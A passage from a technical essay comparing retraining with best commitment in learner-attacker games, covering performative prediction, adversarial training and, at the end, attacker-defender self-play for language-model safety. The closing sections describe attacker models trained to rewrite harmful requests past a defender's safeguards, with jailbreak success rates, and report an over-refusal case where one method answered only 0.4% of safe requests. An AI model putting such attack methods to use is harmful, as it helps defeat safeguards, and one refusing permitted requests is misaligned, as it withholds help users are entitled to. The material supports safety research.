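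In the examples in *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024), the learner leads when people adapt to a published classifier and follows when attackers plant bad training data or users act together to influence what it learns.

How much the learner loses by retraining depends on $k=b^2/(pq)$, the factor by which the error changes in each round. The stable point saves $c^2/\big(2p(1+k)^2\big)$ and the best commitment saves $c^2/\big(2p(1+2k)\big)$. Retraining therefore gives up a share

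$$\Big(\frac{k}{1+k}\Big)^2$$

of the possible saving. That is 4% for $k=0.25$ and approaches 25% as $k$ approaches 1, where retraining stops converging. So if retraining converges at all in this game, it gets the learner at least three quarters of what commitment would.

### Why the gap disappears in zero-sum games

Now subtract the spammer's effort cost, $\frac12qa^2$, from the learner's cost, so that the learner gains whatever the spammer spends on disguise. (For the two costs to be exact opposites, the terms $\frac12pw^2-cw$ also have to come off the spammer's cost.) Each player's cost changes only by an amount that the player can't influence, so the best responses stay the same and retraining follows the same path to 0.8. But the learner's cost after the reply is now

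$$0.75w^2-w-\tfrac12(0.5w)^2=0.625w^2-w,$$

which is lowest at exactly 0.8. The stable point has become the best commitment.

This holds for smooth zero-sum games in general. When the learner changes $w$, its cost after the attacker's reply changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,a'(w).$$

Retraining brings the first term, $\partial L/\partial w$, to zero but leaves out the second, $(\partial L/\partial a)\,a'(w)$. In a zero-sum game, the attacker chooses $a$ to make $L$ as large as possible, so $\partial L/\partial a=0$ and the second term is also zero. In the original spam game, $\partial L/\partial a$ is 0.4 at the stable point and $a'(w)$ is 0.5. With the attacker's reply included, $L$ therefore rises with $w$ at a rate of 0.2, and the learner would gain by lowering its weight. A developer who writes a single objective for both players, as Liu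 and Chawla did, will find no such gap at a saddle point, even if one exists against real spammers.

The order of play still matters in a zero-sum game without a saddle point. The example from Perdomo and colleagues in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 is such a game, because the outcome is always the one that makes the squared error largest:

$$\min_w\max_y\,(w-y)^2=\tfrac14,\qquad \max_y\min_w\,(w-y)^2=0,$$

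where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and $y$ is either 0 or 1. A learner that moves first predicts 1/2 and loses 1/4. One that moves second copies the outcome and loses nothing. If the attacker can randomise, it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the learner's best answer is 1/2, and the expected loss is 1/4 whoever goes first.

### Stable points and performative optima

Most games between a learner and an attacker are not zero-sum, and few are as simple as the quadratic one. Performative prediction gives general results about the gap. Let $D(w)$ be the distribution of data that the model $w$ provokes, and let

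$$R(w,w')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(w)}\,\ell(z;w')$$

be the average loss of a model $w'$ on that data. Repeated risk minimisation is the name Perdomo and colleagues use for retraining until nothing changes:

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_{w'}R(w_t,w').$$

A stable point $w_{\rm st}$ minimises $R(w_{\rm st},w')$ over $w'$, with the data induced by $w_{\rm st}$ held fixed. A performative optimum $w_{\rm opt}$ minimises the performative risk $R(w,w)$, which is the loss of each model on the data it induces. Anagnostides and colleagues note that performative optima correspond to Stackelberg equilibria with the learner as leader, and stable points correspond to Nash equilibria.

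Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on what the model predicts. With one choice of numbers, heads has probability $0.7+0.2w$ and the model predicts $0.5+w$. (The full example also has a mirror-image coin biased towards tails.) The stable point is $w=0.25$, where the model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimum is $w=1/3$, where the model predicts 83% and heads comes up 77% of the time. Overstating the bias increases it, and a more biased coin is easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The best commitment therefore means knowingly deploying a model whose predictions are wrong, and a bank or school might reasonably prefer the stable one.

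Stable points are also easier to verify than optimal ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that a learner can check whether a model is stable using only the data the model produces. To confirm that a model is optimal, the learner would have to know how every other model performs on the data it would produce.

Retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, by the convergence theorem from the discussion of contractions. Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss and $\gamma$ is its strong convexity. Retraining that starts at distance $\delta_0$ from the stable point takes at most about $\log(\delta_0/\delta)\,/\,(1-\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)$ rounds to come within $\delta$ of it.

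### A bound on the distance

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable points and performative optima can't be far apart if the data respond only weakly. Suppose the loss changes by at most $m$ when the data move by one unit. Then

$$\|w_{\rm opt}-w_{\rm st}\|\le\frac{2m\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, give a short proof. They study a learner that prepares for the worst data close to its sample, but the argument works just as well for ordinary retraining:

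$$\begin{aligned}\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w_{\rm opt}-w_{\rm st}\|^2&\le R(w_{\rm st},w_{\rm opt})-R(w_{\rm st},w_{\rm st})\\&\le R(w_{\rm st},w_{\rm opt})-R(w_{\rm opt},w_{\rm opt})\\&\le m\varepsilon\,\|w_{\rm opt}-w_{\rm st}\|.\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality follows from strong convexity, which makes any other model worse than the stable model on the stable model's data by at least the amount shown. The second holds because the optimum has the lowest performative risk, so replacing $R(w_{\rm st},w_{\rm st})$ with $R(w_{\rm opt},w_{\rm opt})$ can only increase the difference. The last compares one model on two sets of data that are at most $\varepsilon\|w_{\rm opt}-w_{\rm st}\|$ apart. Dividing by $\|w_{\rm opt}-w_{\rm st}\|$ gives the bound.

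The same steps show that the stable point's risk exceeds the optimum's by at most $2(m\varepsilon)^2/\gamma$. The 2020 paper gave a weaker bound of $2m\varepsilon(m'+m\varepsilon)/\gamma$, where $m'$ is the most the loss can change when the model moves by one unit. The difference matters when the response is weak, because halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the new bound to a quarter but the old one only to about half.

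In the spam game with weights between 0 and 1, we have $m=\varepsilon=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $m'=1$. The bound on the distance between the two solutions is 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.133. The old formula limits the extra cost to 0.625 and the new one limits it to 0.125, while the actual extra cost is 0.013. The bound is loose even here, so a developer who calculates a large value from it learns little about the real gap.

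As Wang, Wang and Johansson say, the gap comes from myopic methods, which don't anticipate how the data will change. They call the gap irreducible, but this is true only for a learner that is looking for a stable point. A learner that can predict how the data will respond can choose the optimum instead.

### When retraining finds the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found a case where retraining converges to the worst possible model. The data consist of a single value $z=\varepsilon w$, and the loss is

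$$\ell(z;w)=-\beta wz+\frac{\gamma}{2}w^2.$$

Substituting for $z$ gives a performative risk of $(\gamma/2-\varepsilon\beta)\,w^2$. Each round of retraining multiplies $w$ by $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so $w$ converges to 0 whenever $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. But if $\varepsilon>\gamma/(2\beta)$, the risk is negative everywhere except at $w=0$, so $w=0$ maximizes the risk.

When $\beta=\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.75$ and weights are between −1 and 1, the best commitments are 1 and −1, so a learner that starts at 1 already has the lowest possible loss.

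| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model $w$** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.422 | 0 |
| **Loss on the old data, just after retraining** | – | −0.281 | −0.158 | −0.089 | 0 |
| **Loss after the data respond** | −0.25 | −0.141 | −0.079 | −0.044 | 0 |

Each retraining lowers the loss on the current data, and the first lowers it from −0.25 to −0.281. The data then change in response, and the learner's loss ends up higher than before it retrained. If the weights can range from −10 to 10, the stable point is worse than the optimum by 25 instead of 0.25, so the gap can be arbitrarily large.

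This doesn't contradict the distance bound, which is too loose here to rule out any allowed model. With weights between −1 and 1, $m$ is 1 and the bound is 1.5, but every allowed model is within 1 of the stable point.

In this example, the data respond in a way that helps the learner, whereas a spammer's response hurts it. A larger weight produces data on which that weight does better, but retraining misses this benefit because it ignores the learner's effect on the data. The formula for the quadratic game also covers such cases if $k$ is negative when the response helps the learner. Retraining then misses 11% of the possible saving at $k=-0.25$, 44% at $k=-0.4$ and nearly all of it as $k$ approaches −0.5. When $k$ is below −0.5, the learner's cost after the response keeps falling as the weight grows, so the missed saving is limited only by the largest allowed weight, although retraining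 converges until $k$ reaches −1. (The example above is the case $c=0$, where the stable point is also the worst model.) When the response hurts the learner, as in the spam game, the share missed stays below 25% for as long as retraining converges. Miller and colleagues' example is therefore mainly a warning about self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of poor exam results that discourages a student from studying.

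Outside the quadratic game, responses that hurt the learner can still make the stable point much worse than the best commitment. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the learner predicts a number that averages 1 and whose standard deviation is $\varepsilon$ times the prediction. Retraining reaches the stable point, 1, in a single round because the average never changes. The best commitment is $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, because a smaller prediction makes the number less noisy. The loss at the stable point is $1+\varepsilon^2$ times the loss at the best commitment, or twice as large for $\varepsilon=1$ and ten times as large for $\varepsilon=3$.

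We could treat the noise as the choice of an attacker who only wants to raise the learner's loss and adds as much noise as the model's prediction allows. The game would then be zero-sum, but the gap would remain. Retraining treats the amount of noise as fixed, although the attacker would adjust it to the new maximum if the model changed. The earlier argument that the gap vanishes doesn't apply because it requires the attacker's options to be independent of the model, and here they depend on its prediction.

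### Strategic classification

In strategic classification, an institution such as a bank publishes a classifier and people adjust their features to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction. Each person starts with features $x$ and true label $y$, then changes $x$ to the features $x'$ that maximise their benefit minus the cost of the change, while $y$ stays the same. The distribution of people after these changes is $D(w)$. The bank's Stackelberg equilibrium is then the performative optimum, and the convergence theorem and the bounds apply. This gave the first guarantee for repeated retraining in strategic classification.

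The credit-scoring simulation agrees with the theory in the cases where retraining converged. In the version with two features and a small $\varepsilon$, retraining stopped close to the optimum.

Miller and colleagues ran the same simulator and reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared two methods that look for the optimum with two forms of stochastic gradient descent that converge to stable points. The first two were clearly more accurate, even at $\varepsilon=0.0001$, and Miller and colleagues count this as evidence that stable points perform significantly worse.

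That interpretation is doubtful. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, applicants change a feature by one ten-thousandth of its weight, so they hardly respond. The last steps of the proof above show that the stable point's risk exceeds the optimum's by at most $m\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two points. This bound is tiny unless the weights are very large. The difference in accuracy more likely comes from how well each method had minimised its objective. In their separate regression experiment, gradient descent reached a nearly optimal stable point when $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 but made no progress when $\varepsilon$ was 100.

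A more basic reason the simulator is a poor test of the gap is that all applicants shift their features by the same amount. Every score falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the squared weights on the three adjustable features, so good and bad borrowers stay exactly as far apart as before. A bank whose classifier had a separate, unpenalised threshold could move the threshold by that amount. Retraining would find this adjustment after one response, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, and the result would also be the best commitment. The loss function that Perdomo and colleagues print has no such threshold and penalises every weight. Any gap in the simulator, and any failure to converge, therefore depends on that modelling choice. A more realistic test would have to let some applicants change their features more easily than others.

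Wang, Wang and Johansson's experiments on the same credit data have this problem too. Their robust form of retraining settled within 20 rounds for $\varepsilon$ up to 100. Once applicants had responded, it was more accurate than ordinary training at every positive $\varepsilon$ they tried, and its accuracy rose with $\varepsilon$. They suggest that the robust classifier pushes applicants into positions where the two groups are easier to separate. But a shift that is the same for everyone can't separate the groups further, and can only move both relative to a threshold the classifier isn't free to adjust.

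### What newer results change

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that the rate in the convergence theorem is the best possible. On some problems, the distance to the stable point really does shrink by no more than the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ per round. They also give a different condition for convergence, which measures how far two models differ by their predictions instead of their weights. This makes sense for large models, where very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions. (Training on the last two rounds of data together extends convergence slightly beyond the limit for ordinary retraining under that condition.)

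The gap between settled retraining and the best commitment is smaller when part of the data doesn't react to the model, because only the data that react cause the gap. Under the rule from *Partially Performative Prediction*, halving the share of data that reacts in the spam game lowers $k$ from 0.25 to 0.125, and the saving lost by retraining drops from 4% to 1.2%.

When people react gradually, the data depend on their past behaviour as well as on the current model. According to *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Brown and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under suitable conditions, the stable point in this setting is close to the model with the lowest long-run loss.

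Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, drop the conditions on how the data respond by letting the learner randomise over several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data the mixture produces. They show that a stable mixture always exists, and that a learner with $d$ weights can find one with error at most $\delta$ after roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grows as a power of $1/\delta$. The newer method is useful for a company that collects data quickly but can release only a few dozen models a year.

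In the game where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, a learner can mix the prediction 1/2 with one just below it. The outcome is then 0 or 1 equally often, and the learner loses about 1/4, as it would with the best commitment.

Stability doesn't guarantee a low loss for mixtures either. Farina and Perdomo's algorithm finds stable points faster but doesn't lower their loss. They prove that when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma\le1$, the learner can average the models in a mixture into a single stable model, provided the mixture meets a slightly stricter definition of stability, as those from their algorithm do. This works even at exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. But in Miller and colleagues' example with $\varepsilon=0.75$, the only stable model is 0, so averaging leads to the worst model. Using 1 and −1 half the time each would also be a stable mixture under the basic definition,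 and it has the lowest possible loss, −0.25.

Finding the optimum directly can also be hard. In strategic classification, earlier research showed that finding the global optimum is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding a model that no single label change would improve is PLS-hard, which puts it among local search problems with no known efficient method. These are worst-case results, but in the squared-loss game a computer finds the best commitment in seconds.

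### When the predicted reply is wrong

The best commitment is only best if the learner correctly predicts how people will respond. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies people who don't weigh costs and benefits as the standard model assumes. Some forgo a worthwhile change because they feel its cost more strongly than its benefit. A bank that raised its threshold expecting that change then rejects applicants who deserved a loan, which the paper calls over-defence. Others change their features more than they need to and get past a classifier designed for only the smallest sufficient change, which the paper calls under-defence.

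Retraining doesn't require a theory of why people respond as they do, because the new data reflect how they behave. In the spam game, suppose the learner commits to $w=2/3$ in the belief that the spammer's effort will be $0.5w$, but it is really $0.25w$. The learner's cost is then −0.389, compared with −0.395 at $w=0.889$, where retraining would have settled, and −0.400 at the correct commitment, $w=0.8$. If the spammer instead responds twice as strongly as expected, retraining also settles at $w=2/3$, so both procedures give a cost of −0.222. An error of a factor of two in either direction is therefore enough to eliminate the 4% advantage that commitment has in this game.

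## Adversarial training of classifiers and language models

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by shifting every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction, while the picture looks unchanged to a person. The usual defence is adversarial training, which took its present form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2018). The training program searches for the most damaging permitted change to each image, updates the classifier on the changed images, and then repeats the search against the updated classifier.

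Let $\delta$ be the change to an item and $\varepsilon$ the attacker's budget, the most it may shift any one feature. (In the discussion of retraining, $\varepsilon$ stood for the sensitivity of the data.) The aim is

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training poses the worst-case problem from one-shot computation, with the learner as leader. The attacker faces no penalty for changes within the budget and aims only to raise the learner's loss, so the game is zero-sum. But a program that alternates between attacking the learner and updating it seems to follow alternating best responses. Whether it does that or solves the worst-case problem depends on how much the learner changes between attacks.

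There is no formula for the worst change to a neural network's input, so the program searches for it with projected gradient descent. It nudges the pixels several times in the direction that raises the loss, and after each nudge it moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

### A linear game that never settles

Balcan and colleagues model adversarial training as alternating best responses, with a full retraining after every attack. In their game, feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ in one class ($y=1$) and $-\mu_j$ in the other ($y=-1$), and the features are independent within each class. The learner fits a linear classifier by minimising the hinge loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. Here the attacker's best response does have a formula:

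$$\delta_j=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j).$$

It shifts every item in a class by the same amount, towards the other class.

When a feature has mean $\mu_j=0.01$ and the attacker's budget is 0.02, the attacker responds to a positive weight by moving the mean to −0.01. The retrained learner then gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker responds by shifting the original mean up to 0.03, which favors a positive weight again. In the same way, the weight of any feature whose mean is smaller than the budget can never keep the same sign for two consecutive rounds, though it may drop to zero.

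Because of that last possibility, proving that play fails to converge takes more work. Balcan and colleagues consider data with one strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and $d$ weak features, which may have any distribution with a small positive mean. They show that the model never converges if the budget is more than twice every weak mean and

$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu\|}+\frac{\lambda}{2\|\mu\|^2}\right)-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\sigma.$$

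Here $\sigma \geq 1$ is an upper bound on the features' standard deviations, and $\|\mu\|$, the length of the vector of weak means, grows with the square root of $d$. Under this condition, the learner puts a fixed share of its weight on the weak features in every round. All of that weight changes sign or vanishes in the next round, so successive models stay a minimum distance apart. The condition requires many weak features and fairly heavy regularisation. For example, with $p=0.7$ and $\sigma=1$, the last term alone requires $\lambda$ to be above 5.6.

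The game has a Nash equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues prove that its classifier is unique and gives every weak feature a weight of zero. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the strong features by the full budget but each weak feature only by its own mean. This gives the two classes the same average on each weak feature, so the learner gains nothing by using it.

Alternating play would leave this equilibrium even if it started there. When a feature's weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing by shifting that feature, and the formula above, with $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, gives a shift of zero. The learner then finds the weak feature informative and starts using it again. Matching pennies has the same difficulty. Equilibrium requires one player to choose, among several equally good moves, the one that removes the other player's incentive to deviate, but its own payoff gives it no reason to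 prefer that move.

### Perfect accuracy and no robustness

Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 2,000 weak features, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, and a strong feature that predicted the correct label 70% of the time. The attacker's budget was 0.02. Robust accuracy is the share of items that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within its budget. After alternating play, the model classified all unaltered items correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

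The alternative was to put the attacker's formula into the learner's objective before training:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_j|w_j|)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

This is a one-shot computation of the learner's best commitment, and it gave 70% on both measures. The model relied almost entirely on the strong feature.

A short calculation reproduces the first result. Suppose training starts from random weights, so about half the weak features have positive weights and half negative. Retraining on attacked data then gives each weak feature a weight roughly proportional to its new mean.

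| | First 1,000 weak features | Other 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign of the starting weight** | + | − |
| **Mean after the first attack** | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Weight after retraining** | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Mean after the second attack** | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| **Weight after retraining** | 0.03 | −0.01 |

On unaltered data, the weak features add $1{,}000\times0.01\times(0.03-0.01)=0.2$ to the score in the right direction. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the classifier is almost always right. The attacker can lower the score by $0.02\times(10+30)=0.8$, which leaves −0.6 and makes the classifier almost always wrong. In the next round the two groups swap weights, and neither accuracy changes. A developer who tracked only the accuracies would conclude that training had converged, although the weight on every weak feature changes sign in every round.

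The experiment, with a budget of exactly twice the weak mean and $\lambda = 0.01$, doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Balcan and colleagues also prove a sharper version of the condition, but no value of $\lambda$ satisfies it with only 2,000 features this weak. Satisfying it would take about 30,000. So the theorem covers only some of the cases in which alternating play fails.

How good a result 70% on both measures is depends on how often attacks happen. If fewer than 30% of items come from an attacker, a model that is always right on unaltered items and always wrong on attacked ones is more accurate overall.

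Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, for 50 rounds of five gradient steps each. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, the substituted objective reached a robust accuracy of about 80% by the tenth round, while alternating play reached about 20%. With a limit of 96/255 of the range, the figures were about 50% and 0%. At 128/255, both methods ended at 0%. This is unsurprising, because an attacker that can shift every pixel by half the range can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

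### One step for each attack

The most useful part of the MNIST experiment varies the number of gradient steps the learner takes before the attacker moves again. With one step, alternating play was about as robust as the substituted objective. Its robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. The substituted objective did slightly better with more steps.

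Balcan and colleagues call the single-step result surprising, but it follows from a standard theorem about worst-case functions. Let $\phi(w)=\max_\delta L(w,\delta)$ be the learner's loss under the best attack, and let $\delta^*(w)$ be that attack. Danskin's theorem states that if the best attack is unique, then

$$\nabla\phi(w)=\nabla_w L(w,\delta)\quad\text{at }\delta=\delta^*(w).$$

The learner can therefore compute the gradient of the worst-case loss by treating the current attack as fixed and taking the ordinary gradient on the attacked data. The attack would change if the model did, but as in the smooth zero-sum games discussed earlier, that change has no first-order effect on the loss. Danskin's theorem extends this result to attacks that have reached a limit, such as the budget.

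We can check this in the linear game. Where the hinge loss is positive, the substituted loss has slope $-yx_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$ in the weight $w_j$. The ordinary loss on an attacked item has slope $-y\big(x_j-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\big)$, which is equal because $y^2=1$. So with one step per attack, the two methods take identical steps from the same starting point on the same data. They first differ at the second step, when alternating play still uses the attack computed against the old weights.

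Suppose a weak feature has mean 0.01 and the attack budget is 0.02. If the attack is recomputed for the current weight, the average slope of the loss is 0.01 when the weight is positive and −0.03 when it is negative. With a step size of 0.1, a small positive weight falls by 0.001 per step and a negative one rises by 0.003, so the weight hovers around its equilibrium value of zero. If the learner instead keeps using the attack computed for a positive weight, the slope stays at 0.01 after the weight crosses zero, and the weight keeps falling until the learner has fitted the data.

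Standard adversarial training of neural networks computes a fresh attack for each small batch of images, then updates the network's weights by one small step. This is much closer to solving the one-shot problem by gradient descent than to alternating best responses. The non-convergence theorem assumes full retraining, so it does not show that standard adversarial training fails to converge. Balcan and colleagues note that their assumption of exact best responses may not hold in practice.

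The equivalence is weaker for neural networks than for linear classifiers. Danskin's theorem requires the most damaging attack, but projected gradient descent may find only a local maximum, as the local search did in the earlier spam example. If several attacks are equally damaging, a step against one may leave the others as strong as before. The loss of a neural network also isn't convex in the weights, so training could end at a poor local minimum even if it always found the most damaging attack.

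The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. Against a spammer whose spending on changes doesn't benefit the learner, training with small steps on fresh attacks leaves out the learner's influence on the attack, just as retraining does. If the steps converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium rather than the best commitment.

The theorem matters more for a developer who collects a batch of successful attacks, trains until the model withstands all of them, and only then looks for new ones. This is because that procedure is close to playing full best responses, unless the developer also keeps the old attacks in the training data.

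### When no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, assuming that the attacker shifts an item even if the shift doesn't change the classifier's decision. In *Randomization Matters*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who is penalized for changes, and so leaves an item alone unless changing it would flip the decision. They prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium in which both players use fixed moves. Roughly speaking, the attacker moves items just far enough to cross the boundary, which gives the learner a reason to move the boundary.

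In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier and colleagues (2021) let both players randomise, so the learner's strategy is a set of classifiers with a probability for each. They proved that the value of the game then does not depend on which player commits first, and that approximate equilibria always exist.

When a game has no equilibrium in fixed moves, alternating full best responses never settles, wherever the learner starts. The learner can still use gradient descent on the worst-case loss to look for the single model with the lowest worst-case loss. But a learner that picks its classifier at random may do better, as in the game where the filter scans either text or images, provided the attacker can't see which classifier was picked.

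### Language models as attacker and defender

Language model developers now use the same game for safety training. One model, the attacker, rewrites a request to get past the safeguards of a second model, the defender. A third model, the judge, labels the defender's response as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or an answer.

The defender could win by refusing everything if every request were harmful, so half of the requests are benign. The attacker wins on a benign request by making it look suspicious enough for the defender to refuse. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports severe over-refusal with an earlier safety-training method, LLM-LAT. The method stopped nearly all harmful responses, but the share of safe requests that one model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

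Self-RedTeam uses joint self-play, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. Its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other, and it learns from both roles at the same time by reinforcement learning. In the zero-sum version of the game, the defender provably gives a safe response to every prompt if play reaches a Nash equilibrium. This is because refusing always earns the defender a reward of zero. If some prompt drew a response with a negative reward, the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing.

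This guarantee describes only the end point, and play may not reach it when both sides update at once. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work in which two players using a common family of learning rules cycle in zero-sum games. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, whereas the trained attacker rewrites requests from a list, and "safe" means rated safe by the judge.

When the attacker and defender share one set of weights, training converges where the changes that would improve attacking and those that would improve defending cancel out. Either role could still gain from changing alone at that point, so it need not be a Nash equilibrium. A large model may have enough capacity to keep the roles separate, but Liu and colleagues found it critical to rescale the rewards for each role separately.

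In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender as separate models that take turns. The defender trains for a number of steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker trains against the frozen defender. They say this simulates best-response dynamics. Because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks, they first train the attacker on rewritten requests that cover 20 general strategies, with written-out reasoning for each.

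Both papers compare the full game with training against a fixed opponent. The table gives results on two WildJailbreak test sets, one of disguised harmful requests and one of benign requests that look harmful.

| | Harmful requests that succeeded | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Liu and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter model** | | |
| Before training | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Defender trained on fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% |
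| Joint self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% |
| **Wen and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model** | | |
| Before training | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Defender trained against a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Alternating freezes | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The two comparisons gave opposite results. In the first, an adapting attacker made the defender much safer and slightly less willing to answer benign requests. In the second, the defender was more willing to answer benign requests but let through more harmful ones than a defender trained against a frozen attacker. Wen and colleagues fairly describe their result as a better balance, but it doesn't support the idea that an adapting attacker makes a defender harder to break.

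One likely reason for the difference is that the studies used different fixed opponents. Liu and colleagues used a static collection of attacks, while Wen and colleagues used a frozen model that could rewrite any new request in 20 ways. Part of the benefit of self-play may therefore come from facing varied attacks, whether or not the attacker is still learning.

The balance between safety and helpfulness also depends on factors outside the game. When Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary conversation examples into self-play, the model's win rate on a test of general instructions rose from 21.0% to 38.1%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded also rose, from 27.2% to 37.2%. With the same examples added, that share was 50.5% for the defender trained on fixed attacks, so self-play kept an advantage, though a smaller one than before.

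*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes another system in which an attacker model and a defender model train together. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than existing methods, and proposes using the trained attacker to test other models.

### Freezing one side or training both

Wen and colleagues compare their system directly with Self-RedTeam. On the WildGuardTest test set, 2.3% of disguised harmful requests succeeded against their 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.5% against Self-RedTeam's. This difference cannot be attributed to the schedule, because the systems also differ in whether the two roles share weights, how the attacker starts, the learning algorithm and the judge.

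The judge matters because Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to train their models and to score this test. For the Llama model, they copied Self-RedTeam's scores from the earlier paper by Liu and colleagues. Those scores aren't comparable with their own, since even the untrained Llama model let through 18.7% of the WildGuardTest requests in their evaluation and 23.7% in the earlier one.

A fairer test in the same paper uses a different judge, GPT-4o, and five automated attack methods that were not used in training. Wen and colleagues' defender still did better than Self-RedTeam's against all five, but by 4 to 12 percentage points instead of 23. The strongest attack succeeded 54.7% of the time against their defender and 66.9% against Self-RedTeam's.

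Neither paper varies only the schedule. The MNIST experiment could be adapted to do this by keeping the models, the judge and the total amount of training fixed, and changing only the number of steps that one side takes while the other is frozen. The procedure is nearly the same as updating both sides together when each freeze lasts one step, and becomes alternating best responses when each lasts very many.

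Some indirect evidence counts against freezing the defender for long periods. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Training an attacker for a long time against a frozen defender may therefore give the defender only a narrow set of attacks to learn from.

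A two-tactic example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a defender devotes a share $w$ of its effort to guarding against the first tactic and the rest to the second, and loses $1-w$ to the first tactic and $w$ to the second. If it retrains fully against whichever tactic the attacker currently uses, $w$ jumps between 1 and 0, and it always loses 1 to the next attack. If it takes small training steps against fresh attacks, $w$ stays near 1/2, the best commitment, where the loss is 1/2. A language model doesn't forget one defence completely when it learns another, so a real cycle would be less extreme.

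Wen and colleagues ran a test that could reveal such forgetting. They saved attackers and defenders from different stages of training and tested them against each other on 320 requests. If training were going in circles, a late defender would do badly against some early attacker. They report that the attacker improved at first, the defender then adapted, and the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium.

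The check does not show that the result is an equilibrium, because it only involves attackers from the same training run. It is still better than Liu and Chawla's older stopping rule because it includes earlier opponents. A proper test would be to freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it until the attacker stops improving.

The outside attacks come closest to that. Against attackers that plan a conversation over several turns, Wen and colleagues' defender failed on 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before training. In a similar test, Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model failed on 66%, down from 76%. At the equilibrium in the safety theorem, no attack would succeed. The training attackers mostly had only one message, so the defenders may have come close to an equilibrium of a narrower game, which would be little help to a provider whose users can send several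 messages.

### Who leads in a conversation

Stackelberg models of language-model safety differ in who leads because they describe different moves. In a single exchange, the attacker leads because the defender sees the attacker's prompt before answering. Over the life of a product, the provider leads because attackers study the model after its release.

Wen and colleagues have the attacker move first. In their equilibrium, the defender gives the best response to every possible prompt, and the attacker chooses the best prompt knowing those responses. They prove that such a defender is always safe, and describe this as a stronger guarantee than the one for Self-RedTeam. It covers every response the defender might give, not just the average. But the proof does not depend on the attacker. A defender that always gives the highest-scoring response is safe because a safe refusal is always available,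 and the difficulty is in training such a defender.

Their training schedule doesn't quite match this equilibrium either. The attacker optimises against the frozen defender as a stand-in for a perfect one. It doesn't account for how the defender will retrain, so in each round it responds only to the defender's last move, like the attacker in Liu and Chawla's algorithm.

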